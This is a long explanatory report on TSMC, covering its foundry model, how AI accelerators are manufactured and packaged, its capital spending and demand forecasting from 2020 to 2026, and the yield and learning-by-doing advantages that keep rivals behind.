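# Taiwan's chip investment and the world's dependence on TSMC

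## What TSMC does and how an AI chip is made

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes computer chips that other companies design. Its headquarters and most of its factories are in Taiwan, and it makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including nearly all the leading chips for artificial intelligence (AI). According to TSMC's *Company Profile*, the company made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, for uses including data centres, phones, cars and household electronics.

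Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, is an island of about 23 million people off the Chinese coast, with its own elected government, armed forces and currency. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its territory, though it has never governed it, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Most countries, including the United States, trade with Taiwan but have no formal diplomatic relations with it.

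### The foundry model

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon up to 12 inches (300 millimetres) across, in factories called fabs. Modern fabs are very large. According to TSMC's 2025 annual report, four of its complexes in Taiwan could together process more than 13 million 12-inch wafers that year, roughly three-quarters of the company's worldwide capacity. A company that makes chips to other firms' designs is a foundry, and one that designs chips but owns no fab is "fabless". Until the late 1980s, nearly every chip company both designed and made its own chips, as Intel and Samsung still do.

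Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 after a long career at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he recalled that a Taiwanese minister had asked him for a business plan within days. He arrived at the foundry idea largely by elimination. He thought Taiwan had almost no strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, but some potential in manufacturing, so a company that only manufactured chips could build on that potential and avoid the other areas. Chang had also read Carver Mead, an American researcher who had pointed out that chip design could be separated from the technology for making chips.

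Such a company had no obvious customers. The big chipmakers would send work out when their own fabs were full and take it back as soon as they had room, or they would hand over products that were losing them money. Chang was counting on fabless companies, which design chips but don't own a fab, few of which existed yet. He had seen chip designers give up on starting their own firms because they could not raise the money for a fab. TSMC opened with $220 million, 48 percent of it from Taiwan's government and 27 percent from the Dutch electronics company Philips, as Chang told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007). It lost money in 1987 and again in 1990, and depended mostly on the large firms' overflow and unprofitable products until fabless companies began to multiply in about 1991.

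Chang said in the same conversation that those companies "wouldn't even have started" without TSMC, but his own recollections suggest a weaker claim. Dozens of fabless firms already existed before 1991, and they bought their wafers from Japanese chipmakers, whom they trusted more than TSMC. Nvidia, founded in 1993, began working with TSMC only about five years later. AMD, now Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, is older than TSMC and ran its own fabs until it spun them off in 2009.

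TSMC offered customers a supplier with no chips of its own to sell. Chiang (2022), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company*, contrasts it with Samsung, which competes with some of the firms whose chips it makes, and credits this difference with building customers' trust. TSMC also offered customers room to grow. Some rival foundries had customers buy a share of a fab, perhaps a fifth, in return for the same share of its output. Chang thought this was a bad deal for both sides, because a firm like Nvidia could multiply its sales fivefold in a year and outgrow its share within months. TSMC instead pooled its capacity, so that what a shrinking customer no longer needed could go to a growing one.

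Nvidia, AMD and Apple all design chips that other companies manufacture. Nvidia explains in the *Business* section of its 2026 annual filing that it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, and so avoids much of the cost and risk of owning factories. The drawback is that competing chip designers often depend on the same factories.

### From design to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). It passes through companies in at least four countries before it reaches a data centre. The table draws mainly on Nvidia's filing, on Chiang, and on a survey of the AI industry in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026).

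| Stage | Main companies | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | Mostly the United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | Mostly the United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands, with key parts from Germany |
| Masks and wafer processing | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan |
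| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron | Taiwanese companies with plants in Asia, Mexico and the United States |

**Design.** Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. TSMC gives its customers files that specify what each of its manufacturing processes can make and how far apart the shapes in a layout must be, and it certifies design software against those files. TSMC and its partners also offer a library of about 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks. A finished layout is therefore tied to one foundry's process, and moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work.

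TSMC converts the layout it receives from the customer into a set of masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Electron beams write the pattern onto the plate.

**Wafer processing.** A bare wafer then goes through the same cycle repeatedly. One machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive material. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the coating, chemicals wash part of the coating away, and reactive gases cut the pattern into the film beneath. Other steps implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. The early layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them. The process takes hundreds of steps and lasts months. Much of the equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and Chiang describes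 Japan as dominant in the materials.

The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The shorter the wavelength, the smaller the features it can print. *Our business strategy*, by the Dutch company ASML, describes making this light by firing laser pulses at droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in its latest machines. Each droplet becomes a plasma and emits a burst of EUV light. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which ASML developed with the German firm Zeiss. Winston, who writes the newsletter *Frontier*, counts about eleven reflections, each of which returns at most 70 percent of the light. At best, then, about 2 percent of the light reaches the wafer (0.7 multiplied by itself eleven times is about 0.02).

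ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, by Winston's count, out of the 535 systems of all kinds listed in its *2025 Annual Report*. *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that no other company makes commercial EUV machines, though American and Chinese firms are trying to. Intel also buys these machines, which are necessary but not sufficient for making the most advanced chips.

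Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so yield largely determines the cost of each good chip. The first success of TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, at Texas Instruments was raising the yield of one transistor line in 1958 from almost nothing to between 25 and 30 percent. He used physics to work out which temperatures and pressures to try. TSMC now uses machine learning to find defects and trace their causes, but finding the right settings still takes a long time.

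Large chips make the hunt harder. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any one of them ruins a chip, which gives a yield of

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Take D = 0.1 for illustration. A phone-sized chip of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of about 90 percent. An AI processor of 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has a yield of about 45 percent on the same wafer process. Designers recover part of the loss by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones.

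**Testing and memory.** Probes test the chips while they are still on the wafer. This matters more for an accelerator than for most products, because finding a bad processor later can mean scrapping expensive memory along with it. Processors running AI models have to wait for data unless their memory is fast and close by, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The memory companies make these stacks in their own fabs. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

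**Advanced packaging.** AI developers can't use a processor until it has been packaged. TSMC's main method for joining processors to HBM is called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board, and the interposer is mounted on a base that connects it to the board. Several processor chips can share an interposer, which gets around the size limit on a single chip. TSMC has made interposers 3.5 times the area of one lithography exposure since 2024, and planned to start volume production at 5.5 times in 2026. Packaging used to be a fairly obscure part of the business, but demand for CoWoS has surged with AI since 2023.

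**Server assembly.** The packaged accelerators go onto boards and then into servers and racks, along with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled designs connects 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. Carpinelli and colleagues find this stage much harder to trace than the others, because each rack contains thousands of cheaper components and the assembly plants are scattered, some near the data centres they supply. Nvidia describes its supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America.

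### Advanced logic, mature chips and memory

Claims about "Taiwan's chips" often group together products that come from different factories and have different substitutes. Logic chips, such as processors, carry out calculations, while memory chips store data. An important distinction among logic chips is their node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, after 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The number once corresponded to a real dimension of the transistor, and Chiang still defines it that way, but it is now only a label. Chips made on a newer node fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy for each calculation.

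The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in mass production, so the technology it refers to changes over time. At TSMC it has meant N3 and N2 since 2025, when N2 entered volume production and N3 was in its fourth year. "Advanced" is a broader term, which TSMC also applies to its 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes. The distinction matters for AI because accelerators do not have to use the newest node. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, its main AI product in 2025, use a version of TSMC's 4-nanometre process, a refinement of N5, so a strict count of leading-edge chips would exclude them.

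Mature chips come from older nodes, usually 28 nanometres and above. They control engines, drive displays, manage power and handle radio signals, and many more companies can make them. In the 2019 figures that Chiang cites, Taiwan had 92 percent of logic production below 10 nanometres, but the United States had 43 percent of production between 10 and 22 nanometres, and China's output was mostly at 28 nanometres or above. The 92 percent figure is old and covers only logic chips below 10 nanometres, though people sometimes quote it as a share of all chips.

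During the COVID-19 chip shortage, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen sought TSMC's help through diplomatic channels, which did much to make the company famous. But carmakers were mainly short of mature chips, so another leading-edge fab would have done little for them.

Memory chips are a third kind. South Korean and American companies lead in memory, their fabs use different processes, and a logic fab cannot simply switch to making HBM. An AI server needs all three kinds of chip. TSMC has even adapted a 0.18-micrometre process from the late 1990s for the power systems of AI servers.

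## How much has been invested, and how TSMC decides what to spend

TSMC spent about $185 billion on factories and equipment from 2020 to 2025, and about $41 billion more in the first nine months of 2026. Its budget for 2026 is between $60 billion and $64 billion, roughly 50% more than it spent in 2025. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so little of this money will add to the supply of chips before 2028. TSMC therefore has to estimate now how many AI processors the world will want near the end of the decade.

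### Capital expenditure, research, subsidies and pledges

Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends on buildings and equipment that last for years. For TSMC that mostly means fabs and the machines inside them. Research spending is separate. It pays for salaries, experiments and test wafers, and it reduces profit straight away. In the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on capex and $30 billion on research. These totals come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a quarterly conference where its executives present results and answer financial analysts' questions.

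Government subsidies lower what a plant costs its owner. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July 2026 that the company gets government support too, "although we don't announce it" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Pledged money counts as capex only in the year TSMC spends it, so adding pledges to the yearly figures counts some dollars twice. At the same July conference, Wei added $100 billion to TSMC's plans for Arizona, bringing them to $265 billion. When two analysts asked for a timetable, he said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand.

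### Spending since 2020

The table shows TSMC's worldwide capex and revenue in billions of US dollars. The 2026 revenue figure is the company's 2025 revenue plus the 44 percent growth it forecast in October.

| Year | Capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 46 | 38% |
| 2021 | 30 | 57 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36 | 76 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
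| 2025 | 41 | 122 | 33% |
| 2026 (budget and forecast) | 60–64 | about 176 | about 35% |

Spending jumped in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, and stayed close to that level through 2024. In 2025 it rose 37 percent.

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, then $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. The total of $40.6 billion by the end of September was almost as much as it spent in all of 2025. In October TSMC confirmed its budget for the year, although reaching even the low end would require spending more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, well above any earlier quarter of 2026.

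If TSMC spends that much, its total for 2020 to 2026 will be close to $250 billion. A figure of $300 billion or more would have to include earlier decades, other companies or money that nobody has spent yet.

The $250 billion includes TSMC's spending on fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC divides its budget by technology and gives no split by country, but Taiwan's share is certainly the larger one. Wei said in January that TSMC was adding most of its new capacity there, because the sites are close by and work on them goes well. In 2024, TSMC's worldwide capex was $30 billion, while sales of chip equipment in Taiwan, to all buyers, were $16.6 billion, according to SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment makers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because capex also covers land and buildings, but the gap suggests that TSMC's total capex overstates its investment in Taiwan.

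Other chip companies also invest in Taiwan, but on a much smaller scale. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, makes chips with older manufacturing processes and spent about $3 billion in 2024, a tenth of what TSMC spent. ASE packages and tests chips for other companies, and Micron has memory fabs in Taiwan. These companies' plants matter to the supply of particular products, but the total invested depends mostly on TSMC's decisions.

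### How TSMC pays for its plants

Capital intensity is capex divided by revenue in the same period. For 2026, the midpoint of the budget is $62 billion and expected revenue is about $176 billion, which gives 35 percent. The ratio was 44 percent in 2023 and 33 percent in each of the next two years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts it at around 30 percent over those three years, which is too low.

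TSMC is therefore spending twice as many dollars as in 2021 but a much smaller share of its income. According to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 conference, managers expect revenue to grow faster than capex if they do their job properly. In 2026, however, capex will rise by about 52 percent at the midpoint of the budget, and revenue by 44 percent. One year's figures prove little, because TSMC spends the money years before it makes the resulting sales.

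Depreciation links the two. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its useful life rather than charging it all against profit in the year it pays, and each year's portion is that year's depreciation. A $250 million machine with a life of five years adds $50 million a year to costs, whether or not it has any wafers to process. In January, TSMC expected its depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, far less than the rise in its spending. Much of the equipment it is now paying for is not yet in use, so the larger charges will come later.

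A production line for a new node carries its full depreciation from the start, but at first it makes few good chips to spread that cost over. TSMC expected the rapid expansion of N2 to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026.

Even so, gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter. Of every $100 in sales, about $34 went to production, including depreciation, and about $8 to research, administration and selling. That left close to $59 of operating profit, or about $48 after tax at the 17 to 18 percent rate TSMC expected for the year. The capex budget equals about $35 of every $100 in sales. Because depreciation reduces profit without using cash that year, TSMC has more cash available than the $48 of profit.

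In 2025 TSMC's operations brought in NT$2.3 trillion in cash (NT$ is the Taiwanese dollar, worth about three US cents). It spent NT$1.3 trillion on capex, paid shareholders NT$467 billion in dividends, and still had money left over. By the end of September 2026 it held $126 billion in cash and securities, about two years of capex at the 2026 rate. TSMC can therefore expand without waiting for government or bank funding. Its managers do not assume present margins will last. Their long-term target is a gross margin of at least 56 percent, averaged over good and bad years.

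### What the money buys

Between 70 and 80 percent of the 2026 budget, or $43 billion to $50 billion at the midpoint, goes to advanced process technologies. About 10 percent, or $6 billion, goes to specialty technologies, such as processes for image sensors and car chips. The remaining 10 to 20 percent, or $6 billion to $12 billion, covers advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

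An analyst asked in July why TSMC does not publish a separate figure for packaging. Wei answered that the company moves money to wherever a bottleneck appears, sometimes in wafer processing and sometimes in packaging. He said test machines had lately been running short because customers' products needed so much testing. Packaging used to take less than 10 percent of capex. Its share of revenue rose from about 8 percent in 2024 to more than 10 percent in 2025. Wei also said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing method from Intel because it would let customers finish more of the wafers TSMC makes.

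TSMC's spending rises faster than the capacity it buys. In January, TSMC said that the equipment and buildings needed to process 1,000 wafers a month cost substantially more for N2 than for N3. They will cost more again for A14, the 1.4-nanometre node that TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. Prices for the same tools are rising too. When an analyst asked about the increases in the 2026 budget, Wei named customers' demand first and inflation second, but did not say how much each contributed.

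TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. That makes 18 or 19, which fits the "near 20" in AlphaSense's summary. A figure of nearly 25 also circulated after the October conference. It appears in the introduction to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the event, but in the transcript in the same article, Wei says nearly 20.

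About 70 percent of the plants in the current programme are in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of spending and output may differ, because plants vary in size and cost more to build and run abroad. TSMC is expanding N2 production in Hsinchu, in the north of Taiwan, and Kaohsiung, in the south. In Tainan, between the two, it is building an N3 fab to open in the first half of 2027, and in October it announced another there for 2028.

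TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target, and invests in the next one. But it is now building more N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, even though N3 entered volume production in 2022. AI chips are the main reason, since they sustain demand for an older node longer than phone chips did.

None of these buildings can relieve a shortage in 2026, so TSMC is also trying to get more out of the plants it has. It is converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, shifting work among its N7, N5 and N3 lines, and using AI to raise productivity. Wei has said AI raises productivity by 1 or 2 percent, and using it costs almost nothing compared with building a new fab.

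TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. Capacity at the newest nodes grows far faster. TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, though from a small base. N2 brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

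### How TSMC forecasts demand

Wei says it takes more than five years in total to develop a new technology, design a product for it, build the capacity and reach high volume. Customers now begin working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the chips, so the company has a good idea of what they plan to sell, but not of whether people will buy it.

TSMC compares a bottom-up estimate, based on its customers' forecasts, with a top-down estimate of how large the whole market could become. It needs the second because customers' forecasts can add up to more than the whole market. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, three chip designers might each sincerely expect to win half of a market for 10 million accelerators. Together they would order 15 million.

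TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, chiefly the cloud companies that buy accelerators for their data centres. Before setting the first version of the 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months asking them whether the demand was real. "I'm also very nervous about it," he told analysts in January, adding that careless planning would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said AI had increased the number of people using its social media software. Wei also checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich".

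A data centre needs electricity, cooling and racks as well as chips, and chips that arrive before these are ready will sit in a warehouse. In January Wei relied partly on the word of the cloud companies, which told him they had begun planning their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. He had also looked into supplies of turbines, cooling systems and racks. By July TSMC was checking the progress of data centres site by site, including their buildings and racks. In October Wei said the company had sent its own teams to examine construction and power supply in the United States, and that the findings so far were good.

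These inspections are a sensible guard against customers stockpiling chips, but they cannot show whether AI services will earn enough for the cloud companies to keep buying in 2029, when the plants now under construction should be in full production. Much of the evidence on this also comes from companies that want TSMC to build more.

TSMC's forecasts at the start of 2026 were too low. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30 percent that year. It raised the forecast to more than 30 percent in April and slightly more than 40 percent in July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported the October increase to 44 percent. Over the same period, TSMC raised its capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

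TSMC's estimate of the equipment it would need rose much more than its capex budget. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said at an industry exhibition in September that the estimate was 50 percent above its late-2025 level a quarter later and 90 percent above it by July, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026). The midpoint of the capex budget rose by only about 15 percent between January and July. Much of the additional equipment will presumably arrive, and need paying for, after 2026. TSMC said in October that supplies of tools were tight.

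### Too few fabs or too many

In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay on Stratechery, the American technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that TSMC's caution was holding back the whole AI industry. The big cloud companies began to invest heavily in AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but TSMC's capex fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024. Fabs take years to build, so Thompson attributes the current chip shortage to plants that TSMC did not start in those years. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all recently told investors that they could not keep up with demand for computing.

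Thompson does not think that TSMC behaved foolishly. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from its plants, and they do not fall when orders do. Take an imaginary fab that costs $20 billion and has a useful life of five years, so that depreciation is $4 billion a year. Suppose that at full capacity it sells $9 billion of wafers a year and has other costs of $1 billion, which rise and fall with output. Its yearly profit depends on how busy it is:

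| Share of capacity in use | Sales | Other costs | Depreciation | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion profit |
| 50% | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | None |
| 25% | $2.25 billion | $0.25 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion loss |

Real losses could be worse, because a foundry with empty fabs also has to cut its prices. If TSMC builds too little, it gives up some profit, but its customers give up more. A cloud company without enough chips loses the sales those chips would have supported. Thompson's central claim is that TSMC has passed the risk of a wrong forecast on to the cloud companies, which may not notice because lost sales never appear in their accounts. He thinks these lost sales could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

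Thompson's explanation of the shortage relies partly on hindsight. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9 percent in 2023. Even in 2025, after two years of rapid growth, AI accelerators made up only a high-teens percentage of its revenue, and its other markets were only beginning to recover. A manager in 2023 had good reason to hold spending steady. He is still right about the timing, because whatever the reasons for that decision, it began to affect supply in 2025 and 2026.

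Packaging and memory are in short supply as well as wafers. TechSoda relays a claim by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, that the main obstacle in the United States is a shortage of power transformers, some of which will not be delivered until 2029. He said only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of announced data centres were under construction. The cloud companies told Wei the opposite, but they are large firms that had secured their power years in advance. Chips can be the tightest limit for them while newer companies are still waiting for a grid connection.

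Thompson proposes competition as the remedy. He argues that asking TSMC to build more means asking it to take back the risk of unused capacity, which it will do only if it fears losing business to Samsung or Intel. Wei has said that TSMC considers competitors every time it plans capacity, and in October he said that it had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC bears the cost of an empty plant because it pools its capacity instead of selling customers shares of a fab. Customers could also take on the risk by promising to pay for capacity even if they did not use it.

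TSMC has become much bolder since Thompson's essay. In April he judged that its tone had changed from sceptical to convinced, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). Three months later TSMC set its budget of $60–64 billion. The cloud companies' spending has grown even faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending between them for 2026, against about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune and Tom's Hardware. Only part of that money buys chips, and TSMC receives only part of the price of each chip, so its capex need not rise at the same rate. But Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

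The opposite worry is that all these plants will open just as AI spending slows. Shares in Asian chip companies fell sharply on 15 October, the day of TSMC's conference. 박 links the fall to calls for slower AI development, doubts about whether data centres will pay for themselves, and higher interest rates. TSMC answered that it had seen no sign of weaker demand.

If AI demand weakened, TSMC would have few other customers to turn to. Asked in July what was driving the increase in capex, Wei said everything was related to AI. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and server processors, made up 58 percent of revenue in 2025 and 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Demand for cheaper phones and other consumer products is weak, partly because memory has become expensive. TSMC could shift some production between nodes, and its $126 billion of cash and securities would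 carry it through several bad years. A slump would probably reduce its profit a great deal but not threaten its survival.

The events of 2026 support Thompson's view that TSMC had built too little. It is too early to tell whether it is now building too much, because the plants it is paying for will not be in full production until 2028 or 2029. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but will not rule out a dip before then. The company forecasts that its revenue from AI accelerators will grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would bring it to nine or ten times its 2024 level.

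TSMC has not published a budget for 2027. It has said only that its capex for 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years. Three years of spending at the 2026 rate would total $186 billion, and financial analysts expect more. For 2027 alone, Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 张. TSMC could still change its plans if orders fell.

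### The weight of chip investment in Taiwan's economy

TSMC's capital spending of NT$1.3 trillion in 2025 equaled nearly 5 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product of about NT$28 trillion. An equal share of the American economy would be well over $1 trillion a year. The direct boost to Taiwan's economy was smaller than 5 percent, since some of the money went abroad and much of the rest bought imported machines.

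Chips are also Taiwan's most important export. Integrated circuits made up about a third of its exports by value in 2024, and the AI servers that Taiwanese companies assemble add to the island's reliance on the same customers. This has made Taiwan richer but also exposes it to changes in sentiment about AI. Taiwanese shares fell by 3.4 percent on the day in October when Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported TSMC's record profit.

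Land, workers and electricity limit how fast TSMC can expand, and spending more does not quickly remove those limits. Thirteen plants need construction crews and then engineers, and other chip companies in Taiwan are hiring too. In October, TSMC named labour among rising costs.

Wei worries more about electricity. When an analyst asked him in January about power for data centres, he said he worried first about Taiwan's supply, because he needed enough to expand without limits. EUV machines use a great deal of power, and fabs run day and night. S&P Global Ratings estimated in 2024 that TSMC had used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and could use almost a quarter by 2030. That estimate predates the latest increases in the company's plans. Taiwan lost one of its steadiest sources of electricity when it shut down its last nuclear reactor in 2025, and it depends on imported fuel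 for most of its power.

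## Why no other country has built a comparable industry

No other country makes leading-edge chips on a scale similar to Taiwan's, even though Taiwan is running short of land, workers and electricity for new fabs. South Korea comes closest, through Samsung. The United States, China, Japan and Germany all have much larger economies than Taiwan and have subsidised chipmaking. Because TSMC makes more chips than its competitors, it can spread its fixed costs over more wafers and find and remove defects sooner. It also has suppliers and engineers close by, and customers trust it because it sells no chips of its own.

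### The cost of fabs and research

A foundry has to pay for a fab and the research behind a new node before it can sell any wafers. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) puts the price of a fab that uses EUV machines at more than $10 billion, and that of a very large one at more than $20 billion.

Developing a process node costs a foundry the same no matter how many wafers it sells. If a node costs $5 billion to develop, a foundry that sells 2 million wafers on it needs to recover $2,500 from each. One that sells 200,000 needs to recover $25,000 from each, which may be more than customers would pay for the whole wafer.

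A large fab also makes better use of its machines. If one type of machine can handle 10,000 wafers a month and another only 7,000, a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month needs two of the slower machines, which are then idle nearly 30 percent of the time. A fab seven times as large can keep seven fast machines and ten slow ones fully busy. Idle machines are expensive because depreciation makes up roughly 60 percent of the cost of a leading-edge wafer, according to Jones (2018), in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained*. Jones estimated that a 7-nanometre fab in the United States could save several hundred dollars a wafer by growing beyond 15,000 wafers a month. That saving is worthwhile but small compared with the differences that yield can make.

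Fixed costs explain why few companies compete at the leading edge. They do not explain why the largest of them is Taiwanese.

### How yield attracts orders

A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 88 AI processors of 800 square millimetres each, but only about 64 fit, because the chips are rectangular and those that cross the rim are useless. The table compares a leading foundry with a rival that has three times as many defects, assuming that processing a wafer costs $20,000 and that yield follows the formula given earlier, e^(−A × D).

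| | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Yield | 45% | 9% |
| Good chips per wafer, on average | 28.8 | 5.8 |
| Cost per good chip | about $690 | about $3,400 |

To match the leader's cost per chip, the rival would have to sell its wafers for about $4,000 each, an 80 percent discount. For a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, the same defect densities give yields of 90 percent for the leader and 74 percent for the rival, so an 18 percent discount would be enough. A lead in yield is therefore worth much more in AI processors than in phone chips. TSMC's shipments of chips larger than 500 square millimetres will have grown sixfold between 2022 and 2026, according to Nenni (2026) in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*.

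Real gaps are smaller than in this model, partly because designers can switch off faulty circuits. They can also build a processor from two chips of 400 square millimetres and test each one before joining them. The yields are then 67 and 30 percent, so the leader gets a little over twice as many good chips from a wafer, instead of five times.

Contracts protect customers from only part of the risk. A foundry may promise a minimum yield and replace wafers that fall short. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) mentions a contract in which TSMC promised a yield of at least 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. Even when the foundry pays for replacements, the customer has to wait for them, and can lose a season of sales if an AI processor is late.

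Customers therefore have good reason to choose the foundry with the fewest defects, and their orders help it reduce defects further. Each batch of wafers gives engineers more failures to trace, and different designs expose different weaknesses in the process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC told a symposium in April 2025 that defect density falls mainly because of the volume and variety of products. Two quarters before mass production, N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 or N7 at the same stage, although it used a new type of transistor.

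*TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026) reports that customers have since sent TSMC four times as many finished N2 designs as they had for N3 at the same stage. TSMC also said that N2's yield has improved faster than N3's (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges*, 2026). All these figures compare TSMC with its own past. They fit the idea that orders improve yield, but better machines and more research could have had the same effect.

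### What economists have measured

Economists call this effect learning by doing: a producer's costs fall as it gains experience. A common model is

c = k × E^(−b)

where c is the cost of making one more chip, E is experience, measured by everything produced so far, and k and b are constants. If b is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20 percent, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated how much production costs fall with experience for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory in computers. It used each company's quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Because direct cost figures were unavailable, it inferred costs from prices, allowing for changes in profit margins. Costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of experience.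 A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another company, whether or not the other company was in the same country.

Experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered the market and five left. If foundries worked the same way, TSMC's experience with one node would give it little advantage over rivals at the next.

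Goldberg and colleagues found that more of the experience carries over at foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from fabless companies between 2004 and 2019, which give the price, quantity and country of origin of about a fifth of the wafers such companies bought. Like Irwin and Klenow, they inferred costs from prices. When they assumed that a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, costs fell by 4.5 percent with each doubling of experience. The figure rose to 12.4 percent when they included the foundry's experience with other technologies, and to 22.3 percent when they added the experience of foreign foundries.

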